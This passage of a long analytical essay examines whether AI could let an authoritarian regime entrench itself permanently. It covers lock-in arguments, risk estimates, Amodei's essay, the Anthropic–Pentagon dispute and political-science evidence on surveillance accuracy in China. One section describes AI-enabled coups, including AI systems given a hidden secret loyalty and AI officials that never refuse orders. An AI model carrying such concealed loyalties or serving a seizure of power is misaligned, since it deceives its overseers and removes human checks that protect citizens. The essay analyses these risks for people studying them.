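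In the third step, the institution already dominates the world, and natural disasters probably could not dislodge it. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that such disasters have about a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying human civilisation this century, and an AI institution with its own power supply would keep running even if dust blocked out the sun. Because loyal AI systems could run the army, the power stations and the civil service, citizens could no longer bring the institution down by refusing to work. They would have to attack it, and it could watch them closely enough to prevent that.

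As an upper limit, Finnveden and colleagues imagine one AGI per person, watching all the time. In 2022, renting eight chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person for a year would cost $87,600, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. They expect the price of computing to keep falling, as it has in the past, by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After one decade, the bill would be about $117 trillion at the slow end of that range, roughly the size of the world economy, and about $2.3 trillion at the fast end. Constant human-level surveillance of everyone is therefore affordable only if prices keep falling or AI makes the world far richer, and they expect both.

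They also doubt that the institution would need so much, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Censorship would probably be unnecessary, because citizens who hated the regime could do nothing to it. Officials in Xinjiang, by contrast, wanted to know who prayed and who telephoned relatives abroad. A regime secure in the paper's sense might not care about such things, and so might not be totalitarian.

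The paper claims that lock-in of this kind is feasible, and says little about how likely it is. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, since it could simply stagnate. They do offer one reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If a society has a fixed chance h of entering a permanent state each year, the chance that it has not done so after t years is

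(1 − h)ᵗ

If a state of the world has a one in 10,000 chance of ending each year, the chance that it still holds is about 37% after 10,000 years and below 0.01% after 100,000. But this formula covers every permanent state, including extinction and a stable democracy, and nobody knows whether the yearly chance of ending is constant or above zero.

Two of the forecast's assumptions are more doubtful than its engineering. Finnveden and colleagues assume that one institution is already dominant, so they don't explain how a regime would overcome its rivals. They consider getting powerful actors to agree a larger obstacle than cost. Succession may also matter less than Caplan thought. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. But that average includes many ordinary autocrats who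 fell to coups, while Caplan was writing about the few totalitarian leaders whom nobody could remove.

### The 80,000 Hours estimate

The 80,000 Hours profile, which put the risk below 1%, reached its figure by multiplying three guesses about roughly the next century:

- There is a 25% chance that new technology, particularly AI, makes it technically possible for a regime to entrench itself indefinitely.
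- If it is possible, there is a 25% chance that a leader or group tries.
- If someone tries, there is a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is about 0.3%, or roughly one in 330. Finnveden and colleagues' argument bears almost entirely on the first guess. A reader whom they fully convinced would raise it to 100%, and the total would still be only 1.25%:

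| Assumption | Possible | Someone tries | Succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Entrenchment is certainly possible | 100% | 25% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Someone is certain to try | 25% | 100% | 5% | 1.25% |
| Half of attempts succeed | 25% | 25% | 50% | 3.1% |
| One attempt in 100 succeeds | 25% | 25% | 1% | 0.06% |

The estimated chance of success is the lowest of the three guesses, so it has the most room to rise. It is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects other countries and the regime's own citizens to resist, and the profile suggests that readers might help make sure they do. Because the estimate already assumes resistance, a low number does not make resistance unnecessary.

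If each guess were wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the total could be as low as 0.01% or as high as 8%. The calculation may also leave out an important case. The profile says totalitarians might most plausibly shape the distant future by taking over one great power and entrenching themselves there. They could do this without a decisive advantage over every rival, but a foreign army or a freer neighbour could still do what Caplan describes.

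Caplan's 5% estimate covers a thousand years, or about 0.5% per century if the risk is spread evenly, which is close to the 80,000 Hours figure. This agreement is weak evidence, because the 80,000 Hours profile cites Caplan and the two estimates define the outcome differently. Caplan also thought world government was unlikely in the near future, so he would have expected this century's risk to be below that average.

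### Coups without soldiers

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and stop Gorbachev's reforms. They failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. Finnveden and colleagues distinguish rebellions that a regime's own supporters launch or allow from those that succeed despite the supporters' resistance. If loyal AI replaced the supporters, the first kind would become impossible, and the second would become hopeless against a powerful enough regime.

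*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the same reasoning to the seizure of power. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plot. The report describes three ways AI could reduce that need. A head of state could staff the army and the civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone who helps build an AI could give it a secret loyalty, which would remain hidden while governments and armies came to depend on the AI. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning and hacking.

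Replacing human officials with AI makes permanent rule more plausible in a democracy, where the obstacle is usually the number of people who would have to break the law. It also answers Caplan's point about sceptics inside the party, since there would be no human officials to lose faith.

How much protection would be lost by replacing people with AI depends on how often people refuse orders. Officials in Xinjiang seldom overruled the platform, which is discouraging, but some refusals have mattered a great deal, as in 1991. AI need not be more obedient than soldiers, since its makers could train it to refuse illegal orders, but a ruler who controls the training could leave that out.

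These arguments mostly concern technology that does not yet exist, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also cites studies of deployed surveillance as evidence for some of the mechanisms behind lock-in. Research of this kind, such as the "AI-tocracy" study of facial recognition and protest in China, covers years rather than centuries.

### Amodei's essay

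In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be, whereas an autocracy that relied on AI would have no such limits.

He names four tools. Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen at home. AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Personalised propaganda could win over most of the population, and AI advisers could plan strategy. The list of hidden dissenters would change Caplan's argument most. Caplan thought surveillance could not expose sceptics inside the party. Software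 that infers an official's opinions from years of messages might expose them without a brain scan, though there is no evidence yet that any system can do this reliably.

Amodei worries most about China, because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, because a handful of people might use AI to evade the safeguards that normally restrain armies and intelligence agencies. He ranks undemocratic countries with large data centres third and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

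Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter a conqueror, because powerful AI might find the submarines that carry them, or a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment for retaliation. He also argues that defences will need equally powerful AI to keep up. In a footnote, Caplan expected the first country to lose its lead quickly, but Amodei fears that each generation of AI will help to build the next and make the leader harder to catch. Even a balance of power would not satisfy him, because several governments could each repress their own people with AI that those people lack.

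Amodei's remedies include refusing to sell advanced chips to China and banning domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He also thinks American law is out of date. The government could probably record every conversation on public streets without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and build a picture of citizens' loyalties. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later in 2026, he proposed closing the loophole that lets agencies buy data Americans have shared with private companies. He also called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, and for accountability rules that would, for instance, let a court switch such weapons off.

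Some of this is extrapolation. Amodei's prediction that AI could brainwash most people starts from reports of users who became attached to chatbots or deluded by them, which are weak evidence about whole populations. His company, Anthropic, also has a financial interest in the debate. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. A ban on chip exports would hold back its Chinese rivals. But Anthropic soon lost business because of his position on domestic surveillance.

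### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US military began using Claude in 2024. When the contract came up for renewal, Anthropic asked the military to agree not to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered those uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

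The dispute became public in February 2026, when President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. On 3 March Hegseth determined that buying from the company was a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to foreign adversaries. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that he relied on a procurement statute, section 4713 of Title 41 of the US Code.

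On 9 March, Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review its designation as a supply-chain risk and sued in San Francisco over the wider ban on its products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The courts disagreed at first. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). She rejected what she called the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). On 8 April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

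At the hearing on 19 May, the Washington judges were more sceptical of the government. The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might withdraw its product for ideological reasons. Anthropic answered that it could not control its models once the military had installed them on classified systems, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). One judge saw no evidence of malice by the company.

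In late August Lin ruled for Anthropic again. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no grounds to believe Anthropic would sabotage its own model. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The separate case in Washington was still open at the end of August.

These rulings do not show that the Pentagon planned to put Americans under mass surveillance. The two sides disagreed about who should set the limits. The Pentagon held that existing law is enough, but that is true only if the law forbids the surveillance that AI makes practical, and it may not forbid Amodei's examples of street recordings and purchased data. One company's refusal can also achieve little, since the military could turn to competitors that had agreed to its terms. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the restrictions,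 Anthropic could not have checked from outside whether the Pentagon followed them.

### Surveillance as a remedy for catastrophe

Some measures against other catastrophes could create the surveillance that these writers fear. Bostrom raised this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If someone discovered an easy way for one person to destroy a city, governments could prevent disaster only by knowing what everyone was doing. Bostrom illustrated this with a tag, fitted with cameras and microphones, that each person would wear. 80,000 Hours thinks he was describing what might be necessary if technology turned out to be that dangerous, and that some readers mistake the paper for a plea for a global surveillance state.

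Caplan had warned against this line of thought a decade earlier. He argued that movements raise the risk of totalitarianism when they believe that the world faces a grave danger and that only great sacrifices can avert it. His worst case was that exaggerated fears of doom would lead countries to unite under a government that then turned totalitarian. He repeated the warning in an Econlib post that year (2008). But he accepted that a small chance of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity really were doomed without drastic action.

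He estimates that a single world government would raise the chance of lasting totalitarian rule from 0.1% to 25%. Anyone who accepts those numbers and thinks permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction should support a world government only if it would cut the risk of extinction by at least about 25 percentage points. Few estimates of extinction risk are that high. However, the 25% may be too high for a world government created by agreement, because it also covers one created by conquest.

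In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than separate states do. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but that there was at least a modest chance it would not stay one, and no free country would then remain outside to put pressure on it. Finnveden and colleagues add that every civilisation would have to guard against weapons capable of worldwide destruction, whether or not anyone wanted lock-in. If they are right, surveillance systems might be built for this purpose first, and a would-be dictator would only have to take them over.

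Most remedies that safety advocates now propose for AI are narrower than Bostrom's surveillance tag. Amodei wants mandatory tests for models above a computing-power threshold, and an alliance of democracies in which each state keeps full authority over its own affairs. 80,000 Hours suggests international monitoring of where developers build advanced AI. Measures like these do not require a world government, and an inspector who visits a few hundred data centres learns almost nothing about citizens' private lives. The measures would intrude more on privacy if dangerous AI could one day run on a home computer, because inspectors would then have a reason to enter homes.

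## Why some political scientists doubt that AI gives autocrats secure control

Amodei's list of hidden dissenters is useful to a ruler only if the people on it really are dissenters. The political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos of the University of Georgia and Jie Lian of Harvard doubt that any software could draw up such a list for a whole population. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), they argue that better technology can change which errors a regime makes but cannot eliminate error.

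### The calibration dilemma

A program that predicts opposition gives each person a score and, like facial recognition software, needs a threshold. If officials set it low, the police also punish many people who were planning nothing, and the relatives and neighbours of those people may then turn against the government. If they set it high, the police miss more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma, because either error can endanger the ruler.

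Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule in some settings. It can identify known people in controlled places, filter posts with predictable wording and sort leads for human reviewers. Andrey Chernyshov, for example, had already protested in public when the Moscow cameras picked him out. Anastasopoulos and Lian are much more doubtful that AI can find the few people who might cause trouble among millions whom the police have no earlier reason to suspect.

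Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that choosing the settings has become a bureaucratic task in China. Since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required platforms whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion to register details of how the algorithms work and to report changes. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were among the first to file. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as a continual struggle over how much error the regime can tolerate. But the rules cover commercial platforms, so they are better evidence that Beijing wants to control the settings than of how the police choose a threshold.

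### The arithmetic of rare threats

Most people in any country are not organising against the government, which makes organisers hard to find. In a hypothetical province of 10 million people, 1,000 are organisers. A police program that flags 95% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 950 organisers and 99,990 other people, so only about one in 106 of the people flagged would be an organiser.

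The share of flags that are right is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where b is the proportion of the population who are organisers, s is the proportion of organisers whom the program flags, and f is the proportion of other people whom it flags by mistake. Here b is one in 10,000. For half the flags to be right, f would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

The table shows what happens to the same 10 million people with other invented error rates.

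| Program | Organisers flagged | Organisers missed | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 95% of organisers and 1% of others | 950 | 50 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Same program, higher threshold: 50% and 0.1% | 500 | 500 | 9,999 | 4.8% |
| Better program: 95% and 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| Far better program: 95% and 0.001% | 950 | 50 | 100 | 90% |

The first two rows show that officials who raise the threshold spare about 90,000 innocent people but lose track of 450 more organisers. The third row shows that even with a tenfold improvement in the software, the police are wrong about ten of every eleven people it flags.

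Anastasopoulos and Lian give a similar example, in which a program that is 99% accurate searches for ten real threats among a million people and wrongly flags about 10,000. They conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. That is too strong, because the program in the last row of the table nearly solves the problem. London's live facial recognition already has a false-alert rate of about 0.0003%, which would produce about 30 mistakes among 10 million people.

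But the London software only has to decide whether two pictures show the same face. A program that looks for future organisers has to infer intentions from people's friends, journeys and messages, and those of future organisers may look much like everyone else's. Chicago's list of likely gunshot victims, the nearest documented attempt at this kind of prediction, did badly. More computing power would help only if the data contained something that distinguished organisers from other people.

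A regime can also make the problem easier by searching a smaller group. Suppose 20,000 people in the province have attended a protest before, and 800 of the 1,000 organisers are among them. If the police used the original program only on this group, it would flag 760 organisers and 192 other people, so about four in five of those flagged would be organisers. Molly Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, says that China has moved in this direction by collecting data on people with a history of dissent and trying to stop them before they act. This method can't find organisers outside the group, and in this example the police would miss 240 of the 1,000 organisers.

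Officials can also widen the definition of a threat. If they wanted to find everyone who prays at home, and a million people in the province did so, the same program would be right about 91% of the time. The Xinjiang platform's rules about apps and phone calls were closer to this kind of search, so the rarity of terrorists did little to limit the number of people sent to camps. False alarms are an obstacle only for a regime that wants to punish real opponents and leave others alone.

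Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and activists in Moscow painted their faces. Avoiding one signal can create another, though. In Xinjiang, police took notice of phones that dropped off the network. A disguise works best when other people wear it for ordinary reasons. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, recalled in 2026 that when she visited China in 2025, most of the women she saw outdoors wore sun masks that also hid their features from cameras.

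### Zero-Covid and threshold whiplash

Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to swing from one error to the other, a pattern they call threshold whiplash. The Chinese government judges local officials partly by whether they prevent protests and petitions, so officials would rather target too many people than too few. When this provokes a backlash, Beijing takes over, abruptly loosens the rules and tries to repair the damage with propaganda.

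Their main example is the end of China's zero-Covid policy. For nearly three years local officials enforced lockdowns, and the health codes sent some people into quarantine by mistake, without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Officials in Henan had also misused the codes against bank customers.

In October 2022 a protester hung banners on Sitong Bridge in Beijing that attacked the surveillance state and called for the removal of a "dictator". The next month, crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid lockdowns, and some also made political demands. The demonstrations became known as the White Paper protests because people held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censors to block. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the Covid rules. It then suppressed discussion of the protests and punished some of those who had taken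 part.

The episode shows that a government with excellent surveillance can still fail to prevent protests in several cities at once. It is weaker evidence for the calibration dilemma. The codes were set to detect infection, and the officials in Henan did not adjust any threshold. People were also angry about being locked in their homes, and more accurate software would not have changed that. Anastasopoulos and Lian also mention the economic and administrative strain on the government, which could have ended the policy without any protest.

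The government also stayed in power. It gave up an unpopular health policy but kept its cameras and censors, so one could equally read the reversal as evidence that the regime can correct a mistake before it loses power.

Iran is a more violent example. After the 2022 protests, the authorities installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory hijab rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that women kept defying the rules, and that in January 2026 the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining the largest protests since 1979. They attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition and foreign militias rather than AI, and say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

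### The autocrat's information problem

The arithmetic above assumes that the program learned from accurate data. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, also political scientists, questioned that assumption in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), a Foreign Affairs essay. They were replying to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had argued that AI favours tyranny because it lets a central authority gather and use all the information in a country.

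Dictators have always found it hard to learn what is going on because people are afraid to tell them. When a new virus appeared in Wuhan, local officials punished a doctor who had raised the alarm and went on reporting no new cases until after important political meetings. Farrell and colleagues argue that machine learning would repeat false reports like these to the ruler in a form that looks objective. Software trained on arrest records to recognise dissidents would learn whom the police already disliked. The feedback loop in predictive policing works in the same way, but journalists and courts in a democracy have some chance of exposing it.

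A year later, in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Farrell described the essay's claims as plausibility arguments that nobody should stake their life on. He thought that Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego, had found real evidence for them.

Yang started from a trade-off. A ruler wants to stop people from expressing discontent, because others might join in, but the more successfully the ruler does this, the harder it is to find out how discontented people are. This is why some autocracies run opinion polls that only officials may read.

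Yang tested whether machine learning removes the trade-off by scoring 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a political sensitivity model that a Chinese social media company used. According to Farrell, training a censorship program on more of these posts barely improved it, because people had already censored themselves before posting. Adding uncensored posts that Chinese speakers had written on Twitter improved it a good deal. Yang reports in the abstract of a later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, that the program's accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell most during political crises, when a censor needs it most.

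The assumption that people censor themselves is well supported. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of 523 Chinese social media users, 90.4% said they censored themselves at least a little, and 79% said they had had something censored. There is also evidence that censorship changes what software learns. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words that tend to appear near it. Embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, linked ideas such as democracy and freedom to very different adjectives than embeddings trained on the Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks.

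Newer models have the same weakness. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that language models' training data contained text scripted or curated by the Chinese state. When they gave a freely available model extra training on such text, its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions became more favourable. Commercial models also answered more favourably when asked the same questions in Chinese rather than English. Fortune (2026) reports that, in an audit of 6,051 prompts across 37 countries, American models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language. That audit shows only a correlation, but the training experiment supports a causal link.

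An official who asked such a model how citizens view the government might therefore get the government's own propaganda back. But the same research also found that this propaganda now reaches people who use foreign chatbots, which helps the regime.

Rulers can partly get round this problem by using uncensored writing from abroad. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, pointed out that data from democracies makes repressive AI better, though how much better is disputed. Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites academic simulations in which imported data did not make up for the bias in domestic data, and notes that political slang on Weibo differs from slang on Western platforms. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, to avoid giving censors examples of coded language. If Yang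 is right, a totalitarian world government of the kind Caplan feared would lose this source of data.

Language models have probably made sarcastic complaints easier to detect since Yang's experiment. They are trained on more varied text than older classifiers, so they are better able to recognise sarcasm even if few such complaints survive on Weibo. But I know of no model that can detect complaints people never write down, and frightened people write fewer complaints.

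The information problem also matters much less for cameras, because fear changes what people post but not what they look like. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes research by the economist David Yang and colleagues, who found that Chinese companies gained an advantage in facial recognition from the surveillance data that local police shared with them. Rulers have good data on where a particular person went, but much worse data on what people think.

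### How much error a regime can tolerate

The calibration dilemma exists only if false positives harm the regime, and Pan doubts that they always do. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, a 2026 interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, she said that Chinese officials' incentives lead them to accept many false positives to avoid any false negatives, and that they have accepted mass internment as a consequence. In the province of 10 million, a government that detained everyone the first program flagged would catch 95% of the organisers and lock up about 1% of the population. In one county of Xinjiang, the authorities interned more than 12% of adults.

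The Xinjiang files are strong evidence that a regime can act this way, although they date from before 2020 and concern a minority that the rest of the country did little to defend. Whether a government could do the same to its whole population is less clear. In China, 1% of the population is about 14 million people.

Pan thinks backlash depends on how many people a policy hurts. Zero-Covid disrupted daily life for a large share of the population. If most people notice only a drop in street crime, and the errors hurt only a small minority, she doesn't expect much opposition. Her explanation fits both the 2022 protests and the lack of protests over Xinjiang, though two cases could fit other explanations too.

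More recent research suggests that a regime can even reduce the anger by repressing more widely. *Normalization of Censorship* (Tony Zirui Yang, 2025) combined experiments with data on what Chinese censors remove, and found that people regard censorship as less serious when it also covers everyday, non-political content. This is direct evidence against the idea that wider repression must provoke resistance. However, it concerns deleted posts, and people may react differently to arrests.

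Roberts also raised the possibility, in the interview with Truex, that more accurate surveillance could anger fewer people and so be harder to oppose. This contradicts Anastasopoulos and Lian's view that better AI only moves the trade-off somewhere else. Roberts's idea is still conjecture, because nobody has compared public reactions to a more and a less accurate system under the same government.

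Software can also be useful to a censor who does not trust its judgements. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells, and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which supports the state's other controls on information.

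Pan and Roberts do not think AI generally favours rulers. They expect citizens to use it too, for instance to search government documents for evidence of corruption, work that a banned organisation would once have had to do. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, likewise see AI creating pressures and opportunities for every kind of regime.

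### Fear without accuracy

Surveillance can silence people who merely believe that someone is watching. The eighteenth-century English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could look into any cell at any time. The prisoners could never tell whether he was looking, so they would have to behave as if he were. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that governments benefit in the same way when they and their suppliers exaggerate what AI can do, and call this the panopticon bluff.

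Anastasopoulos and Lian think a ruler's control is fragile when it depends on people believing that surveillance works better than it does. People who pretend to be loyal mislead the ruler about how much discontent there is, and they may lose their fear all at once when they see the system fail, for instance by giving someone the wrong colour of health code. To support this, Anastasopoulos and Lian cite experiments from 2015 in which people relied less on an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. This is weak evidence, since declining a computer's advice is very different from ceasing to fear the police. An error-prone system may even be more frightening, because obedient people can't be sure that it will leave them alone.

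There is plenty of evidence that fear keeps people quiet, but most of it predates 2025, and it seldom distinguishes fear of the software from fear of prison. The Chinese users who censored themselves in the 2022 survey may have worried about losing an account, being reported by a colleague or being flagged by an algorithm. Chernyshov and the women in Iran kept protesting even though they knew about the cameras.

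### Cheaper follow-up

In the illustration, the police receive 100,940 names, of which 950 are correct. They could investigate every name. If each case took an officer one working day, the job would occupy about 460 officers for a year, which is not many for a province of 10 million. If the program produced a new list of the same length every week, the police would need about 24,000 officers.

Language models might do much of this work by reading each person's messages and writing a summary for an officer. Suppose the model also correctly flags 95% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of other people. After this second check, about 900 organisers and 1,000 other people remain on the list. A third check of the same quality would remove almost all the non-organisers.

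A second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the first program flagged a man because his cousin is an activist, a language model reading his file may flag him for the same reason. If both checks rely on the same misleading facts, the list of flagged people may hardly shrink, and the police may trust it more because two programs agreed.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports part of the argument. The Insider reports that software now transcribes tapped phone calls in real time for SORM, the Russian security service's interception system, so an officer no longer has to listen to each one. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the leaked Chinese dataset for training a language model to recognise sensitive posts sorted them into 38 categories. Some analysts took the dataset as a sign that software was replacing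 thousands of human censors. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025), the Australian institute's report on Chinese language models, describes a state control system that is becoming a "precision instrument".

These sources show that reading text now takes less work, but not that anyone can judge millions of people accurately. Showing that would require knowing how many of the accused were innocent. According to Law, human censors still make the final decision in doubtful cases, and leaked documents on the censorship technology China exports describe analysts reviewing the alerts and adjusting the system's sensitivity. He also finds it unclear whether AI has reduced the cost of policing dissent. A Taiwanese estimate put China's spending on "stability maintenance" in 2019 at 1,331.7 billion yuan, more than its official military budget. Pan adds that language models also produce large amounts of new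 text, which could raise the total cost of sorting through it all.

Someone must then act on what the software finds. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), Lian argues that the people who enforce a ruler's orders can shirk, defect or disobey, however much the ruler knows. Amodei expects AI to replace those people too, as do Davidson and his co-authors in *AI-Enabled Coups*, but no government has yet ruled a country with autonomous weapons and AI officials.

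## Does surveillance keep regimes in power longer?

If AI helps rulers control people, there should already be fewer protests in places where the police have more of it. Four economists tested this in China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, compared 344 Chinese prefectures, the administrative units below a province. (Cao, Li and Yue later gave the same title to their study of censorship software.)

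### Protests and police contracts in China

The economists took nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 from the Chinese finance ministry's database. They matched the sellers with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial recognition software and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, the economists used GDELT, a project whose software extracts events from news reports. It recorded 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including demonstrations, demands for a change of policy and threats such as boycotts.

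Police bought more facial recognition software and more cameras after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of the software rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly increased before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. Police forces that had acquired the software then hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

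Comparing protest numbers across prefectures would be misleading. Police buy surveillance software where there is unrest, so the prefectures with the most software could also have the most protests, even if the software worked well.

Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which can affect whether people protest on a given day but is unrelated to what the police bought the year before. They used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements. The weather mattered mainly on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, presumably because nobody was planning to protest on other days.

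They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. Leaving out the terms that allow for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time, their equation is

U = aA + bW + cWA

U is the amount of unrest in a quarter, W is how favourable the weather was to unrest, and A is how much facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter. All three are measured in standard deviations from the average. If the software suppresses unrest, c should be negative.

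They estimated b at 0.92 and c at −0.23. A one-unit rise in W therefore increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations, or about 17 incidents, where the police had an average amount of software. The increase was a quarter smaller, at 0.69 standard deviations or about 13 incidents, where the police had one standard deviation more software. The reduction was about 60% where they had more of both software and cameras, but cameras alone made no difference.

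The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half, though the result is somewhat firmer when the economists adjust for population size. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run prefectures. Neither past unrest nor the number of police hired explained the result.

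The software purchases, unlike the weather, were not random. A police force that bought software after a protest may also have recruited informers or threatened the organisers, and the software's estimated effect would then include the effects of those measures. Effective police might also keep protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors seldom target reports of local unrest, and that the results were similar for demonstrations, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

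The study is good evidence that police facial recognition reduced local unrest in China for a few years. It is much weaker evidence about the survival of the regime, because all the prefectures have the same central government, which did not fall. Some scholars think that news of local protests helps Beijing find out which officials are governing badly, in which case suppressing protests would deprive it of that information. The economists do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, two years before the White Paper protests.

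### The gain to the companies

The police contracts also helped the companies that won them. Beraja and colleagues studied companies whose first security contract came from a prefecture with unusually high unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years these companies had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of them were for commercial customers. The companies were about three times as likely to begin exporting, although very few did.

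Police demand seems to have helped Chinese companies advance in facial recognition, which may weaken Caplan's argument that a closed totalitarian state falls behind its neighbours. Beraja and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which AI strengthens the regime and the regime's purchases lead to better AI.

It is doubtful that the same is true of a whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) argues that repression, censorship and surveillance can directly harm a country's ability to innovate. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that companies without contracts suffered, but they studied only facial recognition and could not tell whether the contracts drew talent away from other fields. They suggest that similar forces may explain Soviet success in aerospace and imperial Germany's in chemistry, though both regimes eventually fell.

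### Comparisons between dictatorships

Researchers have to compare countries to learn whether surveillance helps regimes survive, because some regimes fall and others last. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) covers autocracies from 2001 to 2017, a period with 41 collapses. Its index of digital repression combines experts' ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media, filtering and shutting down the internet, and replacing independent platforms with ones the state controls. The index does not measure facial recognition or street cameras. A government can also score high with crude methods such as cutting off the internet, as Eritrea does.

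The table shows what they estimated would follow if a regime's score were one unit higher, which is slightly more than one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Average level |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one protest in a year | 4 to 6 percentage points lower | 58% |
| Number of protests | 6% to 10% lower | Not applicable |
| Yearly chance of collapse, comparing different regimes | 1.3 percentage points lower | 3.7% |
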